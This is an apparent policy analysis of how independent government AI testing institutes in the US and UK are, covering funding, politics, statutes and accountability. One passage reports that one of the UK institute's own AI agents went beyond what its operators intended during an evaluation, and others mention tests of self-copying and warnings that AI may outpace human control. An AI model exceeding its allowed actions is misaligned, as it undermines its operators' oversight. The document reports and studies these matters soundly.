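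The centre also compared a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, with American ones. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent. NIST called the comparison preliminary and said Kimi K3's score for cyberattacks was less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Readers can use such details to judge how much weight to give a result.

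The White House reportedly stopped the centre's public reports a month before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the order as covering reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. ABC News reported in November that the centre had not resumed publication, but the Kimi K3 comparison shows that the halt was not complete. If officials made an exception for Chinese models, foreign readers would be right to suspect that politics affects which results they see. Such an exception would also weaken the security explanation for the halt, since the comparison included a score for cyberattacks.

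Little direct evidence shows whether foreign governments believe these reports. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 and Australia banned it from government devices the following month, but both acted before the centre first evaluated the company. Chinese state media are unlikely to be persuaded. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) dismisses a separate American claim, that Chinese companies copied American models, as anxiety. It does accept test results that favour China, citing evaluations that place Kimi K3 close to the world's best models.

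DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are open-weight models, so anyone can download and test them. A sceptical government can repeat the public benchmarks without permission from the US centre or the Chinese developer. To do the same with most leading American models, it needs the company's cooperation. The centre's independence therefore matters more when it reports on American models, because fewer people can check its findings.

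### Bodies that test but do not decide

The investment finding is the least likely to apply to an AI institute. An independent regulator can reassure a utility because it sets the utility's prices, but an institute has no comparable power over AI companies. Companies may care whether it guards their secrets, but that gives them a reason to share a model with it rather than to build a data centre.

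The telephone study applies more closely. Independence mattered there because governments had a financial stake in the regulator's decisions. Governments can have a similar interest in test results, even without shares in an AI company, because a good result for a national company may bring exports and investment. Protecting an institute's independence should help most with tests that compare domestic and foreign models, and least with tests whose results ministers don't care about.

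Koop and Hanretty's finding could also apply to AI safety institutes, since the ratings measured how well authorities investigated and analysed cases, and institutes do similar work. But authorities with more legal powers also received better ratings, so an institute that can't demand information may do poor work however independent it is.

Reputation probably matters more for an institute than for a regulator, which can enforce its decisions even when people doubt them. The US centre could strengthen its reputation abroad by testing American models the same way it tested DeepSeek's and publishing the results just as prominently. A harsh report on an American model would be especially persuasive, because the centre's government would have preferred a different result.

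## What a body gains from staying close to government

The UK AI Security Institute has built a strong reputation with almost no legal protection from ministers, and its closeness to them may be part of the reason. This section's evidence about AI bodies comes from official letters, parliamentary reports and press accounts of the British institute and the US centre. Older British public bodies show how the law could provide some of the same advantages without ministerial control.

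### What ministers can offer

A government that wants a body to succeed can fund it quickly. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share.

Ministers can also help with hiring. British law normally requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, allows exceptions, including temporary appointments of up to two years without a competition. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. They cite the commission's own January 2026 account of supporting urgent specialist recruitment for a government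 priority.

Some tests depend on secret information. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps real attackers find hard, and governments do not publish that. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre receives reports of attacks from public bodies and companies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister told MPs that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A tester outside government would probably have learned this from the news rather than from the centre.

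The last advantage is democratic legitimacy, because ministers answer to voters. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs from several parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the government must decide which AI risks to accept and must answer to Parliament for those decisions. They nevertheless asked for stronger legal powers over AI companies.

### The same help without control over findings

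A body can have most of these advantages without a minister being able to change its test results. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, depends on the Treasury for money and data. But a 2011 law gives it a right to the government information it reasonably needs and complete discretion over how it does its job, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The chancellor still decides taxes and spending.

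The OBR also shows that a body can start inside government and gain protection later. Ministers set up an interim version in May 2010, and Parliament passed a law protecting the OBR within a year. But in June 2010 the interim body published some job forecasts earlier than planned, and the prime minister quoted them in Parliament hours later, so critics suspected it was helping him.

The law can also give an independent body access to secret information. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who checks how British spy agencies use their powers, has a legal right to the agencies' documents and help. A commission independent of ministers already grants the hiring exceptions, and Parliament could let an institute set its own pay.

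Ministers' attention is harder to guarantee by law. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, and financial markets reacted badly. The law protected the forecasters' judgment but could not make ministers want it. Ministers could likewise ignore an AI institute they found remote or unhelpful, and officials might be slow to share secrets with it even if the law entitled it to them.

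### How Britain set up its institute

The British institute began as a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI safely. Ministers announced £100 million for it in April 2023, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce soon concentrated on safety, and that November the government turned it into a permanent institute without an act of Parliament.

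The institute has stayed inside government since then. In late November 2026, its website still listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had moved to the Cabinet Office.

By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, and measures how well they do on simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than a fivefold increase each year. Narayan (2026) used that result in *Artificial intelligence update* to explain the risks to Parliament.

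Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. They don't say how many the companies fixed in time, which would be a better measure of the institute's effect. OpenAI gave some detail in September 2025, when it reported that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards and that some of the reports had led to engineering fixes.

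Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. Their use of it is more persuasive than the praise for the institute, much of which comes from British politicians and policy specialists who may be inclined to admire a national success.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, was more critical in 2024. It argued that voluntary access limits what the government's institute can test, and that a tester with no power to stop or restrict a release can do little about a bad result. It wanted the government's institute to become part of a wider system of regulation. Two years later, a member of the House of Lords quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel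 Parliament, 2026). That criticism was about the lack of AI regulation, not the quality of the institute's tests.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's access to the prime minister was easiest to see in late November. On Sunday 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham about the risks of AI systems that help build their successors. The next day Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and had the letter published that afternoon.

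De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, although they called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their view that no known method can ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The passages that Burnham and these reports quote contain warnings but no requests for money or legal powers.

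Burnham announced several measures at the same time:

- He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.
- He proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI that he wants to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
- The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
- The institute will offer its expertise to other countries, and independent evaluations to AI companies.

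The compact would rest on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. None of the announced measures would give the institute a statute or protect its findings from ministers.

This is good evidence that a body close to government can get a prime minister's attention, but weaker evidence that the letter changed his mind. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. He told MPs that his statement drew on those conversations as well as the institute's advice.

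The letter is also weak evidence of how ministers would treat an unwelcome finding, because its warning supported what Burnham wanted to do. A harder test came earlier in the year, when one of the institute's own AI agents went beyond what its operators intended during an evaluation. According to Narayan, the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. The incident embarrassed the institute and the government, so publishing the results is some evidence of candour, although the institute was investigating itself.

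### Promises of a legal basis

Critics who say the institute needs a legal basis may want a law that gives it power over companies, such as the power to demand a model before release, or a law that protects it from ministers.

MPs have mostly worried about companies. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned about reports that some developers had not given the institute early access to their models. The November 2026 committee report lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, and powers to restrict or halt a model's use. The committee also wanted the government to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made the institute's work possible.

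Those aims could conflict. Companies that now explain their models freely to testers might send only what the law requires if the testers could also demand documents. One solution would be to leave testing with the institute and give the legal powers to a separate regulator. British law would also have limited reach, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to obtain an unreleased model from a company in California.

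*UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from the British technology law society SCL, summarises the government's reply to the previous committee's 2024 report. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that ministers also planned to make the AI institute an arm's-length body, which in Britain means a public body that a department funds but does not run from day to day. This could have protected it from ministers, depending on who appointed its head and who could give it instructions.

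By 2026 the promise had become much vaguer. In a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By early December ministers did not appear to have introduced a bill to establish the institute in law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they were trying to pass, is mainly meant to protect essential services from attack.

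### Why the American centre fared worse

The US centre also had no statute of its own, but in 2026 it lost two directors and had to stop publishing most of its reports on models. Worse testing alone does not explain the difference. In the same September 2025 account, OpenAI said that the American testers had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one business day.

Several differences might explain why the British institute did better.

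| Possible explanation | British institute | US centre | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £60 million a year | $10 million a year | Political support may explain the money |
| Leadership | Smoother changes and close links to the prime minister | Two directors left within months | The White House reportedly removed one, so turnover is partly the result to be explained |
| Political support | Conservatives founded it and Labour kept it | A new administration changed its name and duties | Labour also changed the British institute's name and duties |
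| Time | A new party took power eight months after its launch | A new party took power about 14 months after its announcement | The British taskforce had started six months before the institute |
| Companies tested | Mostly foreign | Mostly American in its voluntary work | Britain also wants investment from these companies |

Time seems the weakest explanation. The British institute was younger than the US centre was when each first faced a change of government, or about the same age if the taskforce is counted. Political support is more plausible. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with creating the institute and called it a "global asset". But support is hard to measure separately from success, since politicians like to be associated with a body that others admire.

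The nationality of the companies may matter just as much. A harsh report on an American model would usually do less political harm to a British minister than to the White House, because Britain has few comparable companies to protect, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

Researchers can't separate these explanations with only two cases. To measure the effect of money, for example, they would need bodies with different budgets but similar leaders, political support and relations with companies, and almost everything differs between these two. The differences may also reinforce one another, for instance if support brings money, money attracts good staff, and good staff win more support.

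We can learn even less about independence from the comparison, because both bodies have almost no formal protection from politicians and we can't see what would have happened with more. The British case proves that a body can become technically capable without such protection, but the institute might have been just as capable with it, and its luck might not last under a prime minister who dislikes its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Researchers could track how each one fares after a change of government, and compare those that have a statute with those that don't.

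### Accountability that leaves findings alone

A more independent institute would still have to answer for its work. Britain already has several ways to question public bodies without telling them what to conclude, but most would need adapting for AI tests.

At parliamentary hearings, MPs can ask the people in charge why they tested one model and not another. Committees can call for witnesses and documents, but in practice they rely heavily on cooperation. On 7 September 2026, Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The institute had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess, when the MPs were unavailable. The institute did appear at a public hearing on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives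 of four AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

That order was useful because MPs could hear the companies describe their work with the institute and then question the institute. However, British civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. A statute could let the institute's head speak for the institute and disagree with the minister in public.

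Other scientists can check a result if the methods are published. Anyone can use Inspect to repeat a test if they have the questions, the scoring rules and access to the model. The AI Security Institute says that it can't publish all its methods or research objectives because the work is sensitive, and publishing a full set of biological weapons questions would be dangerous. It could still publish how many questions it used, how it scored them and how often two scorers agreed. If it also recorded its plan before testing, with a trusted outsider keeping any secret parts, nobody could drop a measure because its result was awkward without being noticed.

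Auditors check how a body spends its money and whether it follows its own rules. The National Audit Office examines government departments and reports to Parliament, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of the government's policy objectives. Auditors could likewise check whether the institute ran the tests it listed, how long reports waited for approval and who asked for changes, without deciding whether a model was safe. They could also examine incidents like the one in 2026, so that the institute would not be the only judge of its own mistakes.

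Judicial review lets a court decide whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. In England and Wales, a claimant normally has to bring the case promptly and within three months. If the claim succeeds, the court can cancel the decision and send it back to the body, but it does not usually make a new decision itself. So a company could complain that the institute had refused to hear its side, but it could not ask judges to score the model again.

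Judicial review would work better if the institute had a statute. Judges are usually more willing to review decisions with legal effects than advice, and a statute would give them more written duties to enforce. A clear ban on interference would let a court stop a minister from altering a finding. But wealthy companies could also use the courts to delay negative reports, so the statute would need to define when a report could be published during a case.

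Political control is visible when ministers give their directions in writing and publish them. The Bank of England sets interest rates independently, but a 1998 law lets the Treasury give it orders in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury has to put any such order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government has used this power.

A law on AI testing could require similar openness for directions about the institute's subjects and forbid directions about its results. Ministers have already come close to this. In February 2025, the then technology secretary wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about the institute's change of name and focus, ten days after announcing it (Kyle, 2025). A formal rule could require ministers to send such a letter on the day of the announcement and to list the work the institute would drop.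 Ministers could send directions that had to stay secret to a parliamentary committee with access to classified material, like the one that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies.
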